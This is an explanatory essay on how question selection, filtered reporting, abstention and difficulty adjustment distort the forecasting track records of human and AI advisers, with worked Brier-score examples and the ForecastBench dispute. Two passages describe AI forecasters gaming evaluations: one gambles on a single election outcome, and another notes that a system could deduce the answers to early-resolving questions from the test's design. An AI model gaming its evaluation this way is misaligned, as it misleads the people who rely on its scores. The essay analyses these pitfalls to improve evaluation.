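# Cherry-picked questions and survivorship bias in the track records of AI advisers

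## What a track record can show about an adviser

A track record is the set of an adviser's past predictions, with their outcomes, shown to someone judging that adviser. The adviser may be a doctor, a fund manager, a forecasting firm or an AI system. Track records appeal to people who cannot judge an adviser's reasoning, because checking whether a prediction came true usually takes far less skill than making it. They also mislead easily, because a reader who overlooks how the predictions or predictors were selected can mistake luck and editing for skill.

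Philosophers call the problem of choosing whom to believe the novice/expert problem. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) imagines a layperson who has to decide which of two disagreeing specialists deserves more trust, without becoming a specialist himself. He lists five things the layperson might go on: the arguments on each side, the number of other experts who agree, credentials and ratings, signs of interest or bias, and track records. He thinks track records may be the best of the five.

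Laypeople find it hard to judge experts by their arguments because most of the premises lie inside the specialism. They can watch a debate, and if one speaker answers every point while the other leaves objections standing, that is some evidence of who knows more. But Goldman points out that a well-coached witness can sound quick and smooth too. He also uses probabilities to show why counting the experts who agree can mislead. If expert X believes a claim, the weight of that belief as evidence is the chance that X would hold it if the claim were true, divided by the chance that X would hold it if the claim were false. When a second expert Y agrees, that weight is multiplied by the chance that Y goes along with X when the claim is true, divided by the chance that Y does so when it is false. If Y follows X regardless, this second ratio is 1, so Y's agreement adds nothing, and neither would that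 of a thousand such followers. Instances of one AI system (separately running copies, which may still predict differently) can come close to being such followers, since copies that share a mistake will agree on it.

Goldman explains how laypeople can check an expert's past answers even if they have no opinions worth using in the expert's field. They may be unable to answer a question at one time but able to answer it later. Almost nobody in 2000 could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone outside there on that day will know. Someone who keeps getting such answers right in advance must have some knowledge or method that others lack, and a layperson can conclude this without learning the method. Similarly, a customer who could not have named the fault in an air conditioner can see that it runs again after a repair. Because thousands of wrong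 repairs were possible, a lucky guess is a poor explanation.

Goldman acknowledges that this method has limits. A juror cannot collect the past predictions of the expert witnesses in front of him, and most people choosing an adviser are in the same position. Reputation is a doubtful substitute. In a commentary for Project Syndicate, Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for his research on expert prediction, described the sceptics' worry that the media pick experts who please an audience, so the more famous ones may even be less accurate.

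### Why the record matters more with AI advisers

An AI adviser can have an advantage over its user even when the user is good at the subject. A forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen wrote in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that an AI agent can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files. A user could in principle repeat all of this research, but would then have little reason to ask the agent.

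Some forecasts cannot be checked in time. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published in July 2026, the blog's author asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that US respiratory infections would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8, and returned 7%, with 212 sources. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (a forecaster with an exceptionally accurate record) gave 5–10%. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but by Goldman's factor, how reassuring depends on whether the three would have disagreed had the answer been wrong. If they would have agreed anyway, the user has only the systems' results on questions that have already resolved, meaning that the true answer is settled.

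The cofounder of Mantic, a forecasting company, told Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that clients already use its system when making trading decisions, and the company has also worked for the British government. AI forecasters now have respectable track records. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants, for the first time, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July, found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison because the human forecasts date from a single exercise in 2024. The institute lists that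 weakness among its caveats and plans to collect new human forecasts, so the disagreement is mostly about how strongly to state the result.

People seem to respond to accuracy when they can see it. In experiments reviewed in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants relied more on systems they had watched perform well or that the experimenters had described as accurate. But those experiments mostly used bare cues or fixed texts. In a long conversation, an assistant can use rhetoric and emotional language, and it is still unknown how people adjust their trust over repeated conversations of that kind.

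### Scoring predictions

"Right 85% of the time" is a poor summary of a record, because it depends on how hard the questions were. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a forecaster with a perfect record on whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Counting correct answers also ignores how confident each forecast was. Forecasters therefore usually state probabilities, and the most common way to score these is the Brier score, which comes from meteorology. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces it to a 1950 paper by Brier. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better.

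| Question | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it rain tomorrow? | 90% | Yes (1) | 0.01 |
| Will the bill pass this month? | 60% | No (0) | 0.36 |
| Will the minister resign? | 20% | No (0) | 0.04 |

The three differences add up to 0.41, which gives a Brier score of about 0.137. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who says 50% to everything scores 0.25. *Foresight Arena* (2026) collects figures published in 2024 from ForecastBench, the institute's test: 0.096 for superforecasters, 0.121 for the general public and 0.136 for the best AI model working without access to a crowd's forecast. The AI figure is now out of date, but the range is narrow, with only 0.025 between the general public and the superforecasters on real questions.

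An adviser is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance occur. The three probabilities in the table add up to 1.7 expected events and only one occurred, but three questions are too few to show whether an adviser is calibrated. A calibrated adviser may also know little about which events are likely. If five of ten questions turn out yes, an adviser who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Another adviser says 80% on five of the questions, of which four turn out yes, and 20% on the other five, of which one does. This adviser is also calibrated but gets a better score, 0.16, because its forecasts separate the likely events from the unlikely ones. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore splits the Brier score into calibration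 and what it calls refinement, and reports the two separately.

A scoring rule is proper if an adviser gets the best expected score on a question by stating the probability it believes. Such a rule encourages honest answers but does not ensure that the adviser chooses fairly which questions to answer.

The Brier score is proper, meaning that advisers get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. An adviser who believes 80% and says 80% expects a score of 0.16. Saying 90% instead would worsen the expected score to 0.17. The *Scores FAQ* from Metaculus, the forecasting platform that runs the Cup, describes a plausible rule that isn't proper, in which the score is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, the honest answer of about 17% scores 0.72 on average under this rule, while a false answer of 5% does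 better, at 0.80.

The same page shows that the guarantee fails when outcomes affect what counts toward the score. Metaculus scores a forecast over the whole time a question is open. A question such as whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030 can resolve early only as yes. If Metaculus dropped the days after an early resolution, forecasters could gain by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later, whatever they believed. Metaculus therefore keeps those days in the average and insists that the weights "be decided in advance".

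An AI system should also be tested on events that have not happened yet. Its training data may contain the answers to old questions, in which case its "prediction" is recall. Metaculus (2026) gives this as one reason for such testing in its announcement of a benchmark for AI forecasters.

### From ten correct answers to a probability of skill

A good record can be strong evidence of skill. Suppose a skilled adviser is right 90% of the time on yes/no questions, a guesser is right 50% of the time, and the answers are independent of one another. On ten questions fixed beforehand, the skilled adviser gets all ten right with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349, and the guesser with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098. The skilled adviser is therefore about 357 times as likely as the guesser to produce a perfect record.

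The probability that the adviser is skilled depends on both that ratio and how common skill is among advisers. If one adviser in a hundred is skilled, the prior odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying them by the ratio, 357, gives odds of 357 to 99, or a probability of about 78%. If one in a thousand is skilled, the same ten answers give a probability of only 26%.

Each correct answer multiplies the odds by 1.8 (0.9 divided by 0.5), and each mistake multiplies them by 0.2 (0.1 divided by 0.5). Nine out of ten therefore gives a ratio of about 40, and the 78% falls to 29%, so hiding even one error can make a record look much stronger.

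Even an honestly reported 78% measures skill only at questions like those in the record. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions (if this party wins, what happens to the economy?) than on ordinary ones. Forecasts in the Metaculus Cup look about four months ahead, so the contest doesn't test whether its winners can forecast years ahead.

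### Reading the record together with its selection rule

The figure of 357 depends on the condition "fixed beforehand". Yudkowsky (2007) shows why in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, using a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time. Both are equally likely at the start. Someone flips the coin ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The probability that the coin favours heads could then be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

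Three possible rules support his point, though the speaker's words are the same under each. If the speaker had decided in advance to report those three flips, whatever they showed, the answer is 89%. If the speaker picks three heads at random whenever there are at least three, the answer is 59%, because either coin will usually produce that many. If the speaker reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the answer is 6%.

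So the evidence is the record together with its selection rule, and the quantity to compare is the probability of being shown this record under each hypothesis:

odds of skill after = odds of skill before × P(shown this record, if skilled) ÷ P(shown this record, if guessing)

Suppose the adviser with ten correct answers answered twenty questions and shows ten correct ones whenever it has them. A skilled adviser will almost always have ten to show, and a guesser will 59% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls from 357 to 1.7, so the 1% prior probability of skill rises to only 1.7% instead of 78%. Even a suspicion of such selection greatly weakens the evidence. If the reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the record was selected this way, whether or not the adviser is skilled, and a 90% chance that the ten questions were fixed beforehand, the ratio is about 7 and the probability of skill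 is about 6.5%, because nearly all the perfect records that guessers produce come from selection.

One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into $1.94m in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, which Hindustan Times ranks as the sixth-best return in the market's history. A gambler making only fair bets has at most about a 1 in 55,000 chance of multiplying their money that much. That would nearly rule out luck for someone chosen beforehand. But the story spread because of the result, and prediction markets have millions of users, so the return alone can't rule out luck, even if few users gamble that aggressively. A case for skill also needs other evidence, such as the third place that Preseen's system took in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup.

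A track record that somebody selected is still evidence, and it can move belief in either direction. Yudkowsky warns that a reader who objects to filtering only when the evidence is unwelcome need never change his mind. A commenter on his essay, "g", suggests comparing what the arguer presented with what a capable arguer would have presented if the evidence were evenly balanced. Belief should rise if the actual case is better than that and fall if it is worse. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* makes the point statistically, by showing that a data point below the current average can properly raise the estimate once the model allows for censoring. If an adviser was free to show its ten best forecasts and shows seven hits and three misses, that is a reason to doubt it.

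A track record can be selective in several ways. An adviser can choose easy questions, and relative scores, which compare forecasts on the same question, only partly correct for this. It can also skip questions when it is unsure, so some tournaments impute a score for each missing forecast. A sender can choose who gets which prediction, as in the stock-tip mailing scam, where different people get opposite predictions and some see only correct ones. Survivorship bias can arise without anyone intending it, as when failed funds close and drop out of the averages. A developer can also run many AI systems, or many instances of one, and publish only the best result.

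## Choosing which questions to answer

An adviser can get a better Brier score without forecasting any better, simply by answering easier questions. A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose an event has probability p, given everything anyone could know at the time, and the adviser says f. If the event happens, the squared difference is (1 − f)², and if it doesn't, it is f². The expected score is therefore

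p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The term (f − p)² is the adviser's error, which is zero when the adviser states the true probability. The term p(1 − p) depends only on the question, so skill can't reduce it. It is 0.0475 for an event with a 95% probability and 0.24 for one with a 60% probability. Replacing a 60% question with a 95% question therefore improves the expected score by 0.1925, about as much as correcting an error of 44 percentage points.

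The worse of two forecasters can easily get the better average score by answering easier questions. Suppose a pool has 50 easy questions (true probability 95%) and 50 hard ones (60%). Adviser A always states the true probability. Adviser B is always ten percentage points off, which worsens its expected score on every question by 0.01. Each answers 50 questions, but A takes mostly hard ones and B mostly easy ones.

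| | Expected score on easy questions | Expected score on hard questions | Questions answered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | 0.0475 | 0.24 | 10 easy, 40 hard | 0.2015 |
| Adviser B | 0.0575 | 0.25 | 40 easy, 10 hard | 0.096 |

If both had answered all 100 questions, A's expected score would have been 0.144 and B's 0.154. When each chooses its own questions, B looks more than twice as good as A. B is a mediocre forecaster that is good at identifying easy questions, but its average matches the 0.096 that superforecasters scored on ForecastBench in 2024.

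The Brier score is still proper in this example, because B would do better on any given question by stating the true probability. But that guarantee doesn't extend to averages over different questions.

A reader can partly check for this without a second forecaster. If the adviser's probabilities are right, its expected score is the average of f(1 − f) over its own forecasts, which the reader can compare with its actual score. An adviser that sticks to easy questions has a low expected score, so its actual score must be low too if it is to pass. This check only tests calibration, so an adviser that says 50% to everything can still pass.

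### Bets that usually win

Investors face the same problem. In *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (2010), Dean Foster and Peyton Young describe how a manager without skill can choose bets that usually win a little and rarely lose a lot. Suppose a fund insures others against an event that has a 5% chance of happening each year, at a price that makes the fund's expected gain zero. In 95% of years the fund grows by 5.26%, and in the other 5% it loses everything. It still has a 77% chance of five good years in a row and a 60% chance of ten, by which time it would have grown by 67%.

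A Brier score would do little to expose this manager. If the disaster has a 5% chance each year and he honestly says so, he is calibrated and his expected score is 0.0475, which is very good because the event he chose to forecast is rare. When the disaster comes, it counts as one bad forecast among many, because the score is based on probabilities and doesn't include how much the client had at stake.

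He could also gain by exaggerating. A proper score gives honest forecasts the best expected result, but an exaggerated forecast can still be more likely to win. Over ten such years, there is a 60% chance that no disaster happens, in which case a manager who said there was no risk gets a perfect score of 0 and an honest one gets 0.0025. If the disaster happens once, the overconfident manager scores 0.1 and the honest one 0.0925. The overconfident manager's expected score is slightly worse (0.05 against 0.0475), but more often than not he will have the better score after ten years.

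Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe a bolder version for AI systems. A system forecasting 2025 American politics from 2023 might give each presidential candidate a 50% chance, then pick one and answer every other question as if that candidate had won. If each question has a 90% chance of yes under one winner and a 10% chance under the other, the honest forecast is 50%, which earns a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). The gambling system forecasts 90% on every question and expects a score of 0.09 if its candidate wins and 0.73 if not. Its overall expected score is 0.41, far worse than the honest forecast's, but half the time it will beat every honest competitor by a wide margin. Adding more questions about the same election doesn't reduce the role of luck, since they all depend on one event.

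### Judging forecasts only after something dramatic

The adviser's audience can also choose the questions, by looking up forecasts only after something dramatic has happened. After the 2007–08 financial crisis, newspapers sought out the economists who had predicted it and credited them with superior foresight. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter because they had not warned the public of the L'Aquila earthquake. Italy's Supreme Court cleared the scientists three years later.

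Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) use a simulation in *Forecaster's Dilemma* to show how badly this practice can mislead. They drew 10,000 numbers, each partly predictable, and compared three forecasters. The "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part of each number and reported it. The "unconditional" forecaster knew nothing about the individual numbers and always reported their average, zero. The "extremist" knew as much as the perfect forecaster but added 2.5 to every forecast, a large exaggeration given that 95% of the numbers fell below 1.64.

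| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist, who always exaggerates, is by far the least accurate forecaster over all cases but the most accurate on the extreme ones. An extreme outcome usually occurs when the best possible forecast was moderately high and luck pushed the result well above it. Nobody could have predicted the luck, so even a perfect forecaster guesses too low in nearly all of these cases, and the extremist comes closer. The effect disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, because luck then contributes little.

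The same bias affects everyday business. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and asks whether its demand forecast was good. On such days, even a calibrated forecast tends to look too low.

Selection by outcome does more damage to a proper score than question choice does, because it destroys the incentive to be honest on each question. If clients look at an adviser's forecasts only when the event happened, always saying 100% earns a perfect score. Milder selection also pays for exaggeration. Suppose a client reviews the forecast every time the event happens but only one time in ten when it doesn't. The "yes" outcomes then count ten times as much as the "no" outcomes, and the adviser minimises its expected Brier score by saying

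f = 10p ÷ (10p + 1 − p)

An adviser who believes the probability is 10% should say 53%. Lerch and colleagues give the general result that when an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, the best forecast is the true distribution multiplied by that weight.

An evaluator who cares mainly about disasters can still focus on them without rewarding exaggeration. One way is to select cases by what the adviser forecast, such as every time it gave more than an 80% chance of a flood, and check how many floods followed. Another is to fix a high threshold beforehand and score the adviser's stated probability of exceeding it on every occasion, including those when nothing extreme happened. When Lerch and colleagues scored their three forecasters with a rule of this kind, the perfect forecaster again came first, with a score of 0.018 against 0.575 for the extremist.

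### A system that did better on some questions

The choice of questions can also change how an adviser compares with others who answered the same questions. An early AI forecaster is an example, though its results are now dated. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a system that searched for news articles, had language models reason about them, and combined the resulting forecasts. They tested it on 914 yes/no questions from five forecasting platforms. For each question, they simulated forecasting on up to five dates, showing the system only news from before each date, and compared its forecasts with the platform's crowd forecast at the time.

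Overall, the system forecast less accurately than the crowd, with a Brier score of 0.179 against 0.149. The researchers then counted only forecasts that met certain conditions. The system did slightly better than the crowd when the crowd was uncertain, and its lead grew when all three conditions held. When the only condition was having five articles, it was slightly further behind the crowd than it was overall.

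| Condition | System | Crowd | Share of forecasts | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.179 | 0.149 | 100% | 100% |
| Crowd forecast between 30% and 70% | 0.238 | 0.240 | 51% | 56% |
| One of the first three dates | 0.186 | 0.162 | 84% | 100% |
| At least five relevant articles found | 0.175 | 0.142 | 84% | 94% |
| All three | 0.240 | 0.247 | 22% | 43% |

With all three conditions applied, the system's score worsened from 0.179 to 0.240 because the conditions pick out hard questions. The crowd's score worsened even more, leaving the system ahead by 0.007. The system's selection therefore had the opposite effect to adviser B's, since it worsened the system's average score but improved its ranking. Neither the system nor the crowd did much better on these questions than answering 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25. The system's lead was also not much larger than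 the standard errors on the two scores, 0.005 and 0.004, which the researchers thought were probably too small.

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* selects questions about as fairly as anyone can. Its forum version explains that the researchers found the three conditions on a separate set of validation questions before applying them to the test set. They also reported the losing scores next to the winning ones. All three conditions depend on facts available before the outcome, so a user could follow the rule and ignore the system whenever the conditions aren't all met, as if it had declined to answer. But the rule requires a crowd forecast, and anyone who has one can do better by averaging it with the system's. That average scored 0.237 when all conditions held and 0.146 overall, beating both the system and the crowd each time.

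The original abstract claimed that the system surpassed the crowd "in some settings". Halawi and colleagues narrowed this to "a certain relaxed setting" in the NeurIPS version. Later work also found a flaw in the test questions. The dataset contained only questions that had resolved by January 2024. One was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Such a question can resolve early only if the answer is yes, so a system aware of the test's design could deduce the answer. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions had this flaw. There is no sign that the system exploited it, but improving the score by 0.2 on 3.8% of questions would improve the average by 0.0076, which is more than the system's lead.

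AI forecasters soon improved on these results. By July 2025, Lu (2025) had reported in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* that the best models appeared to beat the crowd on 464 Metaculus questions, with no special conditions, but remained well behind superforecasters. In live contests, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, bots trailed professional forecasters in each of four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The gaps ranged from 8.9 to 20 points, although chance could explain the smallest. The debate is now about whether AI systems have caught up with superforecasters, and it depends heavily on how to compare forecasters who answered different questions.

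### Relative scores and difficulty adjustment

A relative score is the adviser's score on a question minus the score of some reference forecaster, such as a crowd or a market, on the same question. If the reference says r, the expected difference is

[p(1 − p) + (f − p)²] − [p(1 − p) + (r − p)²] = (f − p)² − (r − p)²

Subtracting a crowd's score from an adviser's score on the same questions cancels out each question's difficulty, p(1 − p). If the crowd answers all 100 questions in the earlier pool and is always five percentage points off, adviser A gets −0.0025 and adviser B gets +0.0075 (negative is better), whichever questions each of them chose.

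Subtracting a reference forecaster's score corrects for difficulty only if that forecaster knows something about the questions. The baseline score on Metaculus compares each forecast with chance, which is 50% for a yes/no question. A forecaster who always says 50% gets the same Brier score, 0.25, on every question, so subtracting it doesn't correct for difficulty. (Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, but the same point applies.) An adviser can therefore get a high baseline score by answering easy questions. The site's peer score, which compares a forecaster with others on the same question, removes most of that advantage.

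The formula still contains the reference's error, (r − p)², which an adviser can also exploit. Suppose the crowd is exactly right on the easy questions but 20 points off on the hard ones, and B answers 40 hard questions and 10 easy ones while A does the reverse. B's average relative score is −0.022 and A's is −0.008, so B again appears to be the better forecaster, despite being worse than A on every question. Relative scoring removes the advantage of choosing easy questions, but an adviser can still gain by choosing questions on which the crowd does badly. Halawi and colleagues' conditions selected roughly this kind of question.

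The comparison gets harder when advisers have answered different questions and no single crowd or market has answered them all. One solution is a two-way fixed effects model, which treats each score as the sum of a forecaster part and a question part, and finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. It relies on forecasters whose questions overlap. Suppose superforecasters beat an old AI model by 0.03 on questions from 2024, and a new model beats the old one by 0.02 on questions from 2026. The method puts the new model 0.01 behind the superforecasters, although they never answered the same question. This inference fails if the old model has become worse since 2024, perhaps because its training data has aged, or if it is unusually bad at the kind of question asked in 2026.

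Exam boards have a similar problem when pupils sit different papers, and they usually handle it with item response theory. In the theory's simplest form, the log-odds that a person answers a question correctly equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. Budescu, Lewis and colleagues, in *An IRT forecasting model*, adapted this approach to probability forecasts and applied it to the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. Their estimates of skill from the first three years predicted people's Brier scores in the fourth year better than the earlier Brier scores did. This is good evidence that adjusting for the questions makes a score a better measure of skill, at least when many people answer some of the same questions.

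### The dispute over ForecastBench

At first, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) required AI models to answer all 1,000 questions drawn at random from a much larger bank. It also gave 200 of those questions to superforecasters and members of the public, and the superforecasters clearly beat the best model on them.

The superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, while new models kept answering new questions. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute therefore replaced plain Brier scores with difficulty-adjusted ones. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the adjustment differs for the benchmark's two kinds of question. For questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, the Institute measures difficulty by the market's own Brier score. Questions made from templates filled with data series, such as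 inflation or protest counts, have no market price, so the Institute uses the two-way model. The leaderboard gives the two kinds equal weight.

Bastani and colleagues say that this allows a fair comparison between any two forecasters, "even if they predicted completely different questions". Later in the same post, they caution that GPT-4.5, then the top model, shared no questions with the superforecasters, and that the comparison between them was "fully extrapolated through intermediate models".

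The parity claim of July 2026 depends on the same method. The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether each leading system was as accurate as the superforecasters, and got one-sided p-values of 0.41 for Cassi AI's system, about 0.15 for two xAI systems and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's system. None is low enough to reject equal accuracy, but failing to find a difference is weaker than showing there isn't one. The institute also announced that Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

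Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the result, objects to the comparison. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch quotes the Institute's confirmation that the newer models and the superforecasters have answered no questions in common. He says claims that AI has overtaken the superforecasters will remain interesting hypotheses until both answer the same questions at the same time with the same information. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the templates for the data questions are now public, so developers can prepare for questions that were new to the superforecasters.

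The effect of the missing overlap can be partly calculated. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum post from August 2026, recomputes the scores using 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score, the difference between the two, is −0.0173. Cassi's system has an adjusted score of −0.0220 on a different set of questions. The leaderboard then adds the market's average score over all questions, which was 0.0769 in August, so the superforecasters' −0.0173 becomes 0.0596.

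The last step is to change the scale. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, introduced the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. The post described the index as strictly proper until a reader pointed out that taking a square root can break that property. On a single question, the index rewards extreme answers. The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the correction and explained that it doesn't affect the rankings.

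The superforecasters' score of 0.0596 converts to an index of 75.6, down from 80.3 in April. They had made no new forecasts since 2024, and their adjusted score was still −0.0173. Their index fell because harder questions had entered the pool and raised the market average by 37%, and the leaderboard adds that average to everyone's adjusted score. The addition can't change the rankings because it is the same for everyone, but anyone comparing an index from April with one from August would wrongly see a decline in skill.

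Dominus then checked whether the market is easier to beat on some questions than on others, which would be a weakness in relative scores, and found that it is. Most entries do worse than the market, but they compare best where its price is near 50% and worst where it is near 0% or 100%. The difference between the best and worst cases is 0.035, twice the superforecasters' margin over the market. If the superforecasters had happened to get many uncertain questions, the mix could have accounted for much of their score.

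When Dominus corrected for the mix, however, the superforecasters' adjusted score only moved from −0.0173 to −0.0179. They had more questions of middling certainty and fewer near-certain ones than the general pool, but the two effects nearly cancelled. Strong forecasters also vary less. Among the 90 entries that beat the market or were statistically level with it, the difference between the extremes was 0.013 instead of 0.035. The correction is tiny compared with the sampling error, since the 95% interval for the superforecasters' score runs from −0.0354 to −0.0016. For the market half of the leaderboard, having only 57 questions is a much more serious limitation than how those questions were selected.

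This agrees with the Institute's published method. The market's price sets the difficulty of market questions, so both sides are compared with a market on the questions they answered, without going through a chain of older models. The Institute also tested the adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew, including some that received questions that were unusually easy or hard for them relative to the market. Dominus reports that the adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.81 for a peer score and 0.64 for the plain Brier score. The adjustment is a large improvement, but with systems this close together, some could still be in the wrong order even at a correlation of 0.91.

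The correction covers only market questions. The superforecasters' other 521 resolved questions come from data series, where the comparison does depend on intermediate models. Good Judgment's objection is strongest for these questions, and so far nobody has published a similar check of them. AI systems have also done best on these questions, with 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the Institute's preliminary board in July.

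The other gap concerns information. The prices ForecastBench supplies are ten days old by the time forecasts are due, and a price from the due date is more accurate by 0.0076 on average. Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on market questions is only 0.0047, so looking up a fresher price could in principle account for all of it. Copying is plausible, because GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. But Dominus points out that a forecast close to the market price doesn't show how a system produced it, and outside developers don't publish what their systems were given.

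A test on shared questions avoids most of these problems, though someone still has to pick the questions. In one such test, the Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. According to Good Judgment, the AI system matched the market while relying heavily on market-based trackers, and the superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. But the questions covered a single subject, which superforecasters were already known to be good at. The Institute planned its new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026, but Good Judgment would prefer an ongoing contest in which public and private decision-makers propose the questions and forecasters can update their answers.

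## Declining to answer when unsure

An adviser can also improve its accuracy by declining to answer when it is unsure, and clients should often want it to. Suppose a client puts 100 yes/no questions to an adviser that knows the answers to 30 and has no idea about the other 70. If it guesses, it will get about half of the 70 right, so the client receives about 65 right answers and 35 wrong ones and can't tell which are which. If it says "I don't know" 70 times, the client receives 30 right answers and can take the other questions elsewhere. If a right answer earns the client £1,000 and a wrong one costs £3,000, the client loses about £40,000 when the adviser guesses and earns £30,000 when it abstains.

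If an adviser answers 30 of 100 questions correctly and declines the other 70, a record that leaves out the refusals is misleading. A score of "30 out of 30" makes the adviser look able to answer anything, and a client who hires it on that basis will get no answer seven times out of ten.

An adviser that states probabilities still has a reason to skip yes/no questions when it is unsure. It could answer 50%, which tells the client much the same as "I don't know", but that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25, while a skipped question usually gets no score. Suppose an adviser knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions and is unsure of the rest. It would average 0.175 if it answered 50% on the other 70, and a perfect 0 if it skipped them.

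### The risk-coverage curve

Coverage is the share of the question set that an adviser answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. To draw a risk-coverage curve, an evaluator ranks the questions by the adviser's confidence, then works out the risk if the adviser had answered only its surest question, its two surest, and so on down to the last. For the adviser above, the expected results are:

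| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 40 | 35 | 5 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 60 | 45 | 15 | 75% | 25% |
| 100 | 65 | 35 | 65% | 35% |

"100% accurate" and "65% accurate" are both true of this adviser. Each figure describes one point on the curve, and the reader can't tell which point without knowing the coverage.

The area under the curve is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Here it is about 0.17. Another adviser might also get 65 out of 100 right but be unable to distinguish its guesses from its other answers. Its risk would be 35% at every level of coverage, for an area of 0.35. The lowest possible area with 65 right answers is 0.07, but reaching it would require predicting which guesses would be right.

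An adviser can lower the area under its risk-coverage curve either by knowing more or by better judging which of its answers are right. An adviser that is wrong 17% of the time and equally confident in every answer has an area of 0.17. To isolate self-knowledge, an evaluator can compare an adviser's area with the areas that random and perfect orderings of the same answers would give.

The curve shows the choices available, and Chow's rule says which one to take. C. K. Chow developed it for machines that read printed characters and could reject one they found unclear. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs d. An adviser whose answer has probability q of being right expects a cost of 1 − q if it answers. It should therefore answer when 1 − q is less than d, which means when

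q > 1 − d

If declining does a fifth as much harm as a mistake, the adviser should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. If declining does more than half as much harm as a mistake, it should answer every yes/no question, because even a coin toss would do less harm on average than declining. A doctor with an unconscious patient may be in that position, but an investor who can keep the money in the bank is not. The rule minimizes expected harm only if the adviser's confidence matches its true probability of being right. An overconfident adviser will answer too often.

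### SimpleQA and the accuracy of attempted answers

In 2024 OpenAI published SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), a grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The paper reports "overall correct", the share of all questions that the tested model got right, and "correct given attempted", the share of its answers that were right.

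A model could maximise its score for "correct given attempted" by answering only the question on which its confidence was highest and declining the other 4,325. If that answer was right, it would score 100% on this measure and 0.02% overall.

Anyone who sees both figures will spot this trick, and Wei and colleagues published both. They also combined them into an F-score, the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low. The one-question model would have an F-score below 0.05%. These are some of the results, which are now only of historical interest:

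| Model | Answered | Overall correct | Correct given attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 90.8% | 42.7% | 47.0% | 44.8 |
| GPT-4o | 99.0% | 38.2% | 38.6% | 38.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.0% | 28.9% | 44.5% | 35.0 |
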